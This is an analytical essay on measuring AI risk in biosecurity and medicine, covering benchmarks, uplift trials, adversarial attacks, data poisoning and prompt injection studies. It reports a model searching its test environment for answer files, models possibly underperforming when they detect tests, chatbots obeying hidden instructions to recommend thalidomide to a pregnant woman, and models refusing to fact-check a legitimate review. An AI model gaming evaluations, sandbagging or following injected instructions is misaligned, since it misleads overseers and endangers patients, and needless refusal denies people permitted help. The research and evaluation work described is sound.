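Many biologists object that no written test, however hard, covers what people learn with their hands. Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* supports this with the history of the Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute designed the weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory took five years to produce it. Its staff needed the institute's scientists to work with them on site and three years of experiments to adapt the protocol, and the final weapon differed from the original.

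Ouagrham-Gormley adds that some of this knowledge belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up. She also points out that a novice can't tell when a chatbot's instructions are wrong. On a strict definition of tacit knowledge, she must be right that a benchmark misses it, because anything that fits into an exam question has already been put into words.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity specialists take too much comfort from the need for tacit knowledge, a term that covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques such as pipetting and sterile work in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to run a whole protocol and recognise common failures in weeks to months. Learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes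 takes years, which they accept is a real barrier. But they say the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, which hundreds of thousands of people already have. About 7,500 students, some still at school, enter the iGEM competition in engineered biology each year.

Brent and McKelvey, whose 2025 paper for the research organisation RAND came up in connection with poliovirus, go further and want people to stop presuming that tacit knowledge protects anyone. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, recounts in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) that they rely heavily on Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist who used material on the internet to teach himself to make a bomb. They assert that his chemistry was more complex than the manipulations used in work with animal viruses. His case is striking, but it is only one, chosen because he succeeded, and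 making a bomb takes different skills from growing cells.

The two sides are partly discussing different projects. The trained staff at Stepnogorsk failed even though they had the protocol, which is strong evidence that protocols leave things out. However, they were trying to manufacture a weapon in a factory, which takes more work than recovering a single virus. Jia and colleagues' figures show that many people learn laboratory skills, but most of those people learned in easier conditions, with teachers, equipment and no need to hide.

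SecureBio's two arguments are worrying when combined. The VCT tests much the same skill that Jia and colleagues say takes years to acquire, and models now outscore experts on that written test. If a novice could learn the manual skills in a few weeks and get the judgement from a chatbot, tacit knowledge would protect us less than Ouagrham-Gormley believes. Neither a benchmark nor a count of biology students can show whether this combination would work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with a model often reached expert level on written and computer-based tasks. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which reports a trial in a real laboratory, warns that scores may overestimate how much models help people there. Novices' lack of manual skill may not be the only reason,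 since Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the models in that trial often gave wrong advice.

### Passing the examination

Doctors are used to the difference between passing an exam and treating patients, because their training includes years of supervised practice after the written exams. Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*. They write that models now routinely outperform people on licensing exams, but that their performance in practice "remains poorly characterized".

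Many exam questions are also on the internet, so a model's training data may include them and their answers. *Performance of large language models in the Chinese National Medical Licensing Examinations* raises this problem, known as contamination, and cautions against treating exam success as readiness for medical practice. The VCT uses newly commissioned questions to try to avoid contamination.

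Medical researchers would rather see models tested on real patients' records, but a systematic review by Bedi and colleagues in *JAMA* found that few studies of language models in health care had used them. Of the 187 studies covered in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, 45 (24%) used real patient data, 94 used invented patients or questions with no patient at all, and 48 did not explain clearly where their data came from. Almost all (94%) measured accuracy, but only five checked whether a model's confidence matched how often it was right. This matters because a doctor may act on a confident answer without checking it.

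The pattern persists in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, a 2026 review of systems that look up documents before answering. Question answering was the most common application, appearing in 89 of the review's 157 studies.

A high score is supposed to be reassuring in medicine, where it suggests that a chatbot will give good advice, but alarming in biosecurity. A company may therefore be tempted to treat a medical exam as proof that its model helps patients and to dismiss a virology test as book knowledge. Using either score as evidence of real-world effects means assuming that a model that can answer the questions will also change what happens in a clinic or laboratory. Anyone who doubts that assumption in one case should doubt it in the other.

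### Doubts within machine learning

A benchmark has *construct validity*, a term machine learning researchers borrowed from the social sciences, if it measures what it is meant to measure, such as reasoning or skill in virology. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language model benchmarks from the field's leading conferences and warned that weak links between the tasks and the ability they stand for can mislead scientists and policymakers. It called for better standards and included a checklist for people who build benchmarks.

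*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks. Tests of the same ability should give similar results, which is *convergent validity*, and they should agree with each other more than with tests of something else, which is *discriminant validity*. The simplest model behind these checks treats each score as

score = loading × ability + error

where the ability is hidden and the loading is how strongly a particular test depends on it. If two virology tests both have high loadings on skill in virology, models that do well on one should do well on the other. But if a virology test and a law exam rise and fall together just as closely, both may be measuring little more than general ability.

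Reflection AI's results are weak evidence that the VCT measures something more specific than general biology knowledge. Kimi K3 led on both general biology tests but scored about six points below GLM-5.2 on virology. The VCT has only 107 questions, so that gap is about six questions and could easily be chance.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues note in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* that safety benchmarks duplicate one another and that a model may deliberately underperform when it detects a test. Reflection AI saw some models pay attention to how they were being graded. In one set of tasks, models had to use software to design DNA fragments that a laboratory could join together. One model, Beam, searched its test environment for files that might hold the expected answers but found none. A competing model passed every attempt without searching. The tasks covered ten sequences, and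 nobody made the designed DNA in a laboratory.

The gap between even a valid measure of skill and an estimate of risk is larger. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews hundreds of papers on what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far this is from an estimate of risk. To estimate the expected number of attacks from a VCT score, an analyst would need to know whether the model would answer a stranger and whether a novice would know what to ask, and then to estimate the rest of the biorisk chain.

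Models vary widely in how often they refuse dangerous requests. Reflection AI gave 13 models 398 high-risk biology requests that they should have refused. One model refused 77% and Beam refused 65%, but ten of the others refused 36% or less. By contrast, when Turner asked AI agents to check the facts in his review, nearly every model he tried refused to help, apparently because of the subject. Two models with the same virology score could therefore differ greatly in what they would tell a user.

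### Ruling danger out, and ruling it in

A low benchmark score is stronger evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. If an attacker would need help with virology, a model with hardly any knowledge of it can't supply that help. A model with extensive knowledge has one of the things the attacker would need, but the others may still be missing. Ho and Berg similarly write that poor performance is a good sign that a model adds minimal risk, while good performance is highly ambiguous.

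In a patient at low risk, a negative D-dimer blood test makes a clot very unlikely, but a positive result has many other possible causes. The same arithmetic applies to AI models' benchmark scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in five is dangerous, and that 95% of dangerous models and 40% of harmless ones beat the experts on a benchmark. A model that doesn't beat the experts then has only a 2% chance of being dangerous, while one that does has a 37% chance. The higher figure is a good reason for more tests but doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

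A low score is reassuring only if the model tried to answer correctly and the testers gave it a fair chance to do so. Reflection AI marked refusals on the VCT as wrong answers, so a model that could answer but refused would have scored the same as one that couldn't. On World-Class Biology, the company counted refusals separately, and excluding them raised Beam's score only slightly, from 37.9% to 39.8%. The difference would be larger for a model that refused more often.

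### After models overtake the experts

Benchmarks can provide reassurance only if some models fail them. Suppose the harmless models in the example improve until 95% of them beat the experts too. A model that beats the experts would then have a 20% chance of being dangerous, the same as before the test, so the result would no longer distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

Ho and Berg found that by mid-2025 models had rapidly approached the top score on most public biological benchmarks, with the VCT as the main exception. That year Anthropic said it could not clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give serious help with weapons, which was an admission that it no longer had reassuring results to rely on. Ho and Berg thought the evidence still fell well short of showing that amateurs could make a weapon, but also that Anthropic was largely right to take precautions. These views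 are compatible because a company can lose its grounds for saying that a model is safe without gaining proof that it is dangerous.

Harder questions postpone the problem. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, shows why old questions stop being useful. In a common version,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. With *a* set to 1, a model whose ability is five units above the difficulty answers correctly 99.3% of the time, and one that is six units above does so 99.8% of the time. No realistic number of repeats would make that question a good way to tell them apart. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, applied the method for RAND and found that many tasks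 had stopped being informative. A set of hard tasks still separated the models, and recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are theoretically relevant to real-world risk. Benchmarks can therefore still show that a new model does something its predecessors could not, even if they can't show what an attacker would gain from it.

Writing harder questions also requires people who know the answers. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which several models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer key, and began to wonder how to measure progress where expert knowledge is no longer a reliable standard. A disagreement with the key is almost certainly the model's mistake when the model is below expert level, but once it is above that level, someone may have to run an experiment to find out which answer is right, making the benchmark expensive.

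Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", even though Beam came first on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and tied for third on the VCT. The company gives this rating when a model does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open models. It also cited refusal tests, a small trial with volunteers and the practical barriers to misuse. This is a reasonable judgement of Beam's marginal risk, but it leaves open how dangerous the models already available are.

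## Demonstrated attacks: when one success counts as proof

An attack demonstration can rest on a single result, unlike a benchmark score, which summarises hundreds of answers. If a researcher makes a system fail or misuses it under test conditions, that proves it can be done. For example, the supplier of the hospital chatbot might promise that no hidden instruction in a referral letter can make it reveal a patient's record. One letter that makes the chatbot reveal a record proves the supplier wrong, however many other letters failed.

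### What one success proves

This is an existence proof. It refutes the claim that something can't happen, but doesn't show how often it will. A success on the thousandth attempt refutes the claim just as well as a success on the first. If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts, and a 95% chance in 300. Failures prove less than a success does. If all of a team's 100 attempts fail, the team can be fairly confident only that the success rate is below about 3%, which could still leave a chatbot vulnerable to someone willing to keep trying all day.

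Machine learning conferences accept papers whose main result is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that work. This makes sense for software because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, so an attack that works on a researcher's copy will often work on other people's. Attempts also take little effort, and the attacker chooses the input, so it hardly matters how rarely that input would occur by chance.

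Clinicians have to decide whether to use the system, so they ask whether any patient was harmed. A hospital that gives up a useful tool over a flaw nobody exploits may hurt more patients than it protects. Biologists ask whether anyone built the design and whether it worked, because most designs for living things fail.

### Altered medical images

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues tested adversarial examples on medical image classifiers. They built three, modelled on well-known published systems: one to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, one for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and one for melanoma in photographs of moles.

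They attacked each classifier both by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice and by adding a visible patch with a calculated pattern. As a control, they added a patch taken from a real image that the model had classified with great confidence. The table gives the share of images each classifier got right.

| Images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Mole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
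| Invisible change, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible change, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Calculated patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Calculated patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch from a real image (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The control patch did much less damage, so the calculated pattern must have caused most of the collapse. The team prepared the black-box attacks on a separately trained model with the same architecture, so a real attacker would have to know or guess the architecture. The team thought this was realistic because most successful medical image classifiers were adapted from a handful of public models.

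These results show that a classifier can be highly accurate on ordinary images but inaccurate on images someone has tampered with. But the team tested its own classifiers, not products in clinical use, and the experiment involved no hospital or patients.

### The argument from billing fraud

In March 2019, *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, by Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, presented the argument to doctors and policymakers in *Science*. The article acknowledged that nobody had yet found a sophisticated attack of this kind in health care. It based its case on motive, because American doctors want higher payments from insurers, which want to pay less and increasingly use machine learning to check claims.

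Some doctors already "upcode", or bill for a more expensive service than the one they provided. Others choose, from several accurate codes, the ones insurers are more likely to pay. On its website, the Endocrine Society advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject that combination, and to bill instead for the specific conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Finlayson and colleagues expected that if insurers began to require a photograph of a mole before paying for its removal, some doctors would eventually alter the photographs.

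Finlayson answered sceptics the same month in an *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019). Asked whether these attacks were the biggest concern about machine learning in health care, he replied "Nowhere close!" He worried more about problems such as models that fail on new groups of patients. He called the image attacks hypothetical because he could find no insurer or regulator using image recognition to approve anything. He also thought people were unlikely to use them to injure patients. He noted that ways to hack pacemakers had existed for more than a decade, and few people seemed motivated to use them.

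He did defend the comparison with billing, arguing that anyone who shapes data to influence an algorithm is attacking it, even by trial and error. By that definition, attacks on medical AI are probably common, but the common ones are unlike those in the experiment. The experiment shows that image classifiers are easy to fool, and the billing practices show that people have reasons to fool an insurer's software, but neither is evidence that altered images have harmed a patient.

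Finlayson also argued that the attacks matter even where no one would attack the model, because they test its worst-case performance. A model that changes its diagnosis when nothing medically relevant has changed has not learned what a doctor means by melanoma, which is a good reason to distrust it. But the attacks can't show how often ordinary images cause the same failure, because the calculated noise has almost no chance of arising naturally.

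Finlayson and colleagues didn't want hospitals to wait for models that nobody could fool, because such models were not close and delay might do more harm than good. They suggested storing a digital fingerprint of each image when a device captures it, so that investigators could detect later changes. A dermatologist can also fool a classifier by carefully choosing the camera angle, and the fingerprint would not detect that.

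### Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the material a model learns from. Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated this in a 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*, planting false medical information in a popular dataset for training language models. According to PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on a US government patient safety site, even a small amount of misinformation could produce a harmful model. The simulation did not show whether an attacker could get the same text past an AI company's own checks, or whether patients would act on the answers.

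Babatunde Carew, who appraised the paper for other clinicians, considered its use of a single training dataset a significant limitation. Carew wrote that the study supported an existing habit of using medical chatbots to supplement standard reference works and viewing their answers critically. For a clinician who already checks the answers, it matters little whether an error comes from sabotage or an ordinary mistake by the model.

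Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, drew on 41 security studies. They report that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough to compromise a model, and that these attacks typically succeed at least 60% of the time. The number needed doesn't seem to grow with the size of the dataset, so a hospital can't rely on a large dataset for protection. In a dataset of a million images, 250 poisoned images would be 0.025% of the total.

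They then imagined eight attacks on health care. In one, an insider corrupts a radiology model so that it misses pneumonia in a particular group of patients. They call these scenarios projections, not documented incidents, and put medium confidence in five and low confidence in three. None received a high rating, which required direct support from studies relevant to health care. Their estimate that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to notice an attack is also a judgement, and there is no record of real cases to check it against.

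### Prompt injection in simulated consultations

In a prompt injection attack, someone slips instructions into the text that a model reads. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) tested this on commercial chatbots. The team wrote 12 patient conversations, and five clinicians graded how harmful the bad advice would be in each. The team ran each conversation on three small models, three times with hidden instructions and three times without, which produced 216 dialogues. An attack counted as a success if the model gave an unsafe recommendation at the fourth of six turns.

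The models gave the bad advice in 102 of the 108 dialogues with hidden instructions (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 without them (3.7%). The bad advice was still present at the sixth turn in 75 dialogues. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite followed the hidden instructions every time. Claude 3 Haiku did not follow them in six dialogues, including all three where they told it to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

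The team later tried a refined version of the thalidomide attack on three larger models. It worked five times out of five on GPT-5 and on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and four times out of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. None of these models recommended the drug without the hidden instructions.

These results prove that the models' safeguards can fail, but the small number of trials makes the rates uncertain. An attack that works 60% of the time would fail three times in a row about 6% of the time and succeed five times in a row about 8% of the time. Claude 3 Haiku's three refusals are weak evidence that it was safe, and five successes out of five don't show that an attack always works. The paper also reports success in 33 of 36 dialogues for the most dangerous scenarios, but it lists five such scenarios, which would make 45 dialogues. Lee and colleagues seem to have swapped the figures for two groups. The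 correct figure is probably 42 out of 45, which is nearly the same rate.

The study appeared in a medical journal and looks partly like a clinical trial, with control dialogues, significance tests and clinicians' ratings of harm. But it had no patients. The chance that a consultation ends in harm is roughly

P(harm) = *t* × *s* × *a*

where *t* is the chance that someone has tampered with the consultation, *s* is the chance that the tampering works, and *a* is the chance that the patient then follows the advice and suffers for it. Lee and colleagues measured only *s*. Their study offers no way to tell whether *t* is one in a thousand or one in ten million. The value of *a* also varies with the advice. A patient can buy red ginseng, which some of the attacks promoted, without asking anyone, but would normally need a prescription for thalidomide.

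In the test of larger models, Lee and colleagues assume that malicious code in the patient's web browser changes the question before it reaches the chatbot. This attack is a little odd, because such code could probably change the answer on the screen too, without fooling the model. They reply that instructions could also arrive through plug-ins or through documents that a chatbot retrieves, as with the referral letter. Those routes are more worrying for a hospital, but the experiments didn't test them. Lee and colleagues call the danger "an imminent threat" and say chatbots for patients are premature, which goes further than their evidence. They list the lack of clinician oversight among the study's limitations.

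### Forty thousand molecules

In 2021 Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which designs drugs with AI, to speak at a conference about how its work could be misused. The company's scientists had never considered the question. Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins took a model that normally avoids toxic molecules and set it to look for them instead. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* reports that in less than six hours the model proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. They included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons, although the training data contained no such agents. The model predicted that some of the new molecules would be more toxic than any publicly known chemical weapon.

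The company made none of the molecules and did not check whether anyone could. A scoring model predicted their toxicity, and a search for the highest scores also collects molecules that the model overrates. The known weapons are the best evidence that the scores reflected real toxicity, because their toxicity is well established. No comparable evidence supports the scores of the new molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, therefore treats the result as proof of how easily a drug design model can be redirected, not as proof that the molecules are toxic.

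Urbina, Ekins and two co-authors published the result in 2022, and some specialists were unimpressed. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) wrote that just about anyone in the field already knew such models could be used to design toxic molecules. He thought a real threat was very unlikely because no model could reliably judge whether a molecule was practical to make, a weapon needs properties besides toxicity, and the existing agents are deadly enough.

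Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), of Spiez Laboratory and ETH Zurich, were more worried in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*. One of them had also co-written the paper on the 40,000 molecules. They called that work a wake-up call but agreed that an attacker would find established chemical weapons easier than new ones. They also noted that early fears of 3D printing helping people make chemical or biological weapons had not come true so far.

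Officials responded quickly. Ekins lists contact with the White House in March 2022, a talk to the Australia Group (countries that coordinate export controls on such weapons) in June, and a call from the FBI. Von Csefalvay had feared this kind of response because he expected the publicity to lead to rules that would hinder research without making anyone safer. The specialists and the officials could both have been reasonable, since a result that teaches chemists nothing about making weapons can still alert a government to a possibility it had overlooked.

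### Sixteen viruses

A bacteriophage is a virus that infects bacteria. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) used AI to design complete genomes for such viruses, and then made them. Their models, called Evo, learn patterns from DNA much as a chatbot learns from text. Their template was a well-studied virus with 11 genes that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. They released a preprint in September 2025, and *Science* published the paper in August 2026.

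The New York Times (2026) reported that Evo generated 700,000 candidates, of which the researchers made 285, and that 16 of those produced working viruses. Some multiplied faster than the natural template. King and colleagues found that a mixture of the new viruses overcame two strains of *E. coli* that resisted the template, while a comparable mixture of natural relatives did not. Electron microscopy confirmed that one virus's shell contained a protein from a distantly related virus.

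The failures show why biologists don't trust designs that exist only on a computer. About 94% of the 285 genomes failed, even though the team had picked them as the most promising. At that success rate, a laboratory would have to make 52 genomes to have a 95% chance of at least one working virus. Fifty-two attempts on a chatbot might take minutes, but the team had to make the DNA for each genome and test it in bacteria. The same rate may not apply to chemicals, but the failures are a reason to doubt that all 40,000 molecules would have been as toxic as predicted.

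### A computed result and a laboratory result

Outside scientists argued about the viruses too, but none of those quoted in the coverage doubted that they worked. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI designs functional bacteriophages from scratch*, the biologist Marc Güell called the study very robust. Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist at the same university, pointed to the low yield. He judged the safety risk lower than for ordinary language models, because someone has to test each genome in the laboratory. Oliver Crook, a protein chemist at Oxford, told the New York Times that the viruses were not radically new. They were more than 90% similar to existing ones, according to Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*

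The laboratory work therefore settled a question that the chemists' calculation could not, and critics turned to asking how far the result would extend. The comparison is suggestive at best, because journalists chose which scientists to quote and the two papers differed in other ways. The chemical paper was a short commentary written as a warning, while the virus paper was a full research article with a possible medical use.

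The viruses disprove the claim that AI can't design a working genome, but they don't show that AI could design a virus that infects people, because King and colleagues had kept such viruses out of the training data. Crook said more experiments were needed to learn whether the method works as well on other groups of viruses. Víctor de Lorenzo, another scientist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, worried that researchers might one day extend the method to viruses that attack particular human tissues.

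Allison Berke of RAND told Scientific American that nobody has a good sense of how quickly the ability to design viruses is improving. She said US lawmakers seem to be waiting for a "shocking demonstration" before they act. To give them the kind of proof that convinced biologists about bacteriophages, someone would have to make a dangerous virus and show that it works.

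## Controlled trials with people

Researchers can learn how much AI would help an attacker without making anything dangerous. They give volunteers a harmless task that needs similar skills, let some of them use a chatbot and restrict the others to the internet. They then compare how many in each group succeed, and call the difference the uplift. If the researchers assign the chatbot at random, the study is a randomised controlled trial. AI risk researchers adopted the method in stages, beginning in 2023 with a study that had no comparison group.

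### The first studies

Soice and colleagues had students with no scientific training ask chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four pathogens and outlined how to obtain them. But no students did the same task with only a search engine, so nobody could tell how much the chatbots had added.

In a 2024 RAND study, 36 people planned a biological attack on paper, some with a language model and some with only the internet. The study found no significant difference in how workable the plans were, though they were slightly better with one of the two models and slightly worse with the other. Participants used the models' public versions, which sometimes refused to answer, so the result reflected the models' safeguards as well as their knowledge.

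OpenAI's study of the same year included 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. With GPT-4, the experts' average accuracy was 0.88 points higher on a ten-point scale and the students' was 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The experts used a research version that refused fewer requests, so their larger gain may have come from the model rather than their expertise.

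All three studies tested only what people could write down. A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in the United States, tested laboratory work. Researchers randomly assigned ten employees with no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and a ChatGPT model, and gave them three days to get harmless bacteria to make a human protein. They found no significant difference, but with only ten people, only a very large difference would have been significant. If the group were split evenly and all five people with the chatbot succeeded, along with two of the other five, the usual test for small samples would give a p-value of 0.083, above the 0.05 threshold.

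### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran a far larger trial in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people from the Boston area who had no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates. After giving them all a four-hour course on using language models, Active Site randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions about biology.

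Over eight weeks, the participants worked through up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and the list of available materials included some that were useless for the tasks. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive and growing, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a harmless virus that can't multiply on its own. Together these stood in for recreating a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants also had a warm-up task, measuring small volumes of liquid, and a final task, measuring RNA.

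The team closely followed the design of a clinical trial. It preregistered the main question and filed a detailed analysis plan before anyone analysing the data knew who was in which group. An independent statistician randomly assigned participants to groups using a public source of random numbers. Participants knew whether they had a chatbot, but the scientists who judged their samples did not know which group each sample came from, because two couriers had collected the samples and mixed the groups together.

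The team lowered the amount of virus needed for success, because it had given participants too little material to reach the original target, and it replaced a statistical test that doesn't work well when few people succeed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, its paper on the trial, discloses both changes to the plan and states that the team made them before learning who was in which group. Clinicians care about the timing because researchers who have already seen the results can choose whichever target or test gives the result they want.

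| Task | Models and internet (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks (main result) | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The main result depended on four people with models and five without. The difference was not significant (p = 0.759), and the result surprised most of the people who had made forecasts about it.

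The cell culture result came closest to significance, with a p-value of 0.059. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and the p-value was 0.025. A clinician would give that second p-value little weight, because people who stay to the end may differ from those who leave, and because the team tested four tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. If the models had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 19%.

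Other results also suggested that the models helped, though. People with models succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average. The team also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, the team combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that a language model makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the estimate is compatible with language models moderately hindering people or substantially helping them.

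Participants with access to models thought them less helpful in week eight than in week two, while those without access became more convinced that a model would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

### What the null result rules out

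Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, asks readers of AI safety evaluations to consider what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports, two questions she learned to ask of biology papers as a student. Active Site's main result rests on nine successes among 153 people. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The trial gives fairly good evidence against a fivefold increase but can't rule out a doubling.

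A standard formula shows how many people it would take to detect a doubling. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with the models, the number needed in each group is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The values z₁ and z₂ depend on the risks of error that the researchers accept. With a one-sided significance level of 5%, z₁ is 1.645, and with 80% power, z₂ is 0.842. A doubling would take the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, so

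n = 6.18 × 0.176 / 0.00436 ≈ 250

The trial had groups of 77 and 76 people, but it would have needed about 250 per group, or about 280 with the stricter test that the team used. The team chose its sample size because it expected success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but far fewer people succeeded. The team later calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

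The result is more informative about the difference in percentage points. The expected rise was 21.6 points, from 18.8% to 40.4%. A rough calculation from the counts gives a 95% upper limit of about seven points, so a rise of 21.6 points is very unlikely. Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, had earlier estimated the epidemic risk from AI that enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make influenza. Mid-2025 models seem to have helped these participants less than that, even though the virus they were making is generally simpler to build than influenza.

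The usual error rates suit drug trials better than tests for danger. They allow a greater chance of missing a useful drug than of endorsing a useless one, which makes sense if selling people a drug that doesn't work is the worse mistake. In a trial of whether chatbots help people make viruses, the worse mistake is to miss a real effect. Researchers could swap the two error rates without recruiting more people, because the sample-size formula adds z₁ and z₂, and swapping them leaves the sum unchanged. However, they would get more false alarms about harmless models.

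Even a precise result would have covered only part of the biorisk chain. Active Site made the work easier than it would be for an attacker by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some of the work, and letting people attempt each task without having to use the product of the previous one. But participants also had only eight weeks and could not email scientists or post questions on forums, limits an attacker would not face. No one has measured the combined effect of these differences.

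### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Many people took the trial to confirm that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. In November 2026, SecureBio and RAND questioned that interpretation after reviewing the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Rodriguez and colleagues focused on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method before doing anything by hand. This part happens entirely at a computer, where models ought to be most useful.

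Choosing the right materials was harder than the original analysis had suggested. Of the 60 people in the models group who requested materials, that analysis counted 56 as having asked for the right ones. Only 12 of the 56 succeeded (21%), so most people seemed to have failed at the bench. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used the right pieces with the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded at the bench, 12 did (41%).

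The models were responsible for much of this, since they often gave wrong advice about the choice. Active Site's paper also noted that they frequently suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials, so the two teams disagree mainly about how many failures this explains. If all 60 people had made the right choices and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished. That would be 32% of the group with models, compared with 18% of the group with only the internet.

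This is probably too generous, because those who picked the right pieces may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the others might have failed there even with the right pieces, and they present 41% as an upper limit on the success rate. Correct advice on this task would not have been enough for the main result either, because fewer than one in five people managed to produce the virus.

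They also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect that future trials could find more uplift. This is plausible, but they are predicting how people will perform from a test of the models' advice. No comparable trial with 2026 models has appeared. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still relied on Active Site's trial for its account of novices in the laboratory.

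### Novices or experts

Some critics think the trial recruited the wrong people. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that better models help experts before they help novices, because experts know what to ask and can tell when an answer is wrong. A company that waits until novices succeed may therefore release several models that already help experts. The post adds that past attackers often had scientific training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology, and a senior biodefence researcher probably carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001.

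One reader replied that novices far outnumber experts. If one person in a million were willing to kill millions of people, there would be 300 such people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology doctorates. The experts would be the greater danger only if each were more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice.

A long chain of steps can produce an advantage that large, as in Sandberg and Nelson's model. If an expert has a 90% chance of passing each step and a novice has a 10% chance, the expert is 729 times as likely to complete three steps and 6,561 times as likely to complete four. Going from three hard steps to four would then shift the greater danger from novices to experts. The post's author replied to the reader mainly that trials of experts would give an earlier warning.

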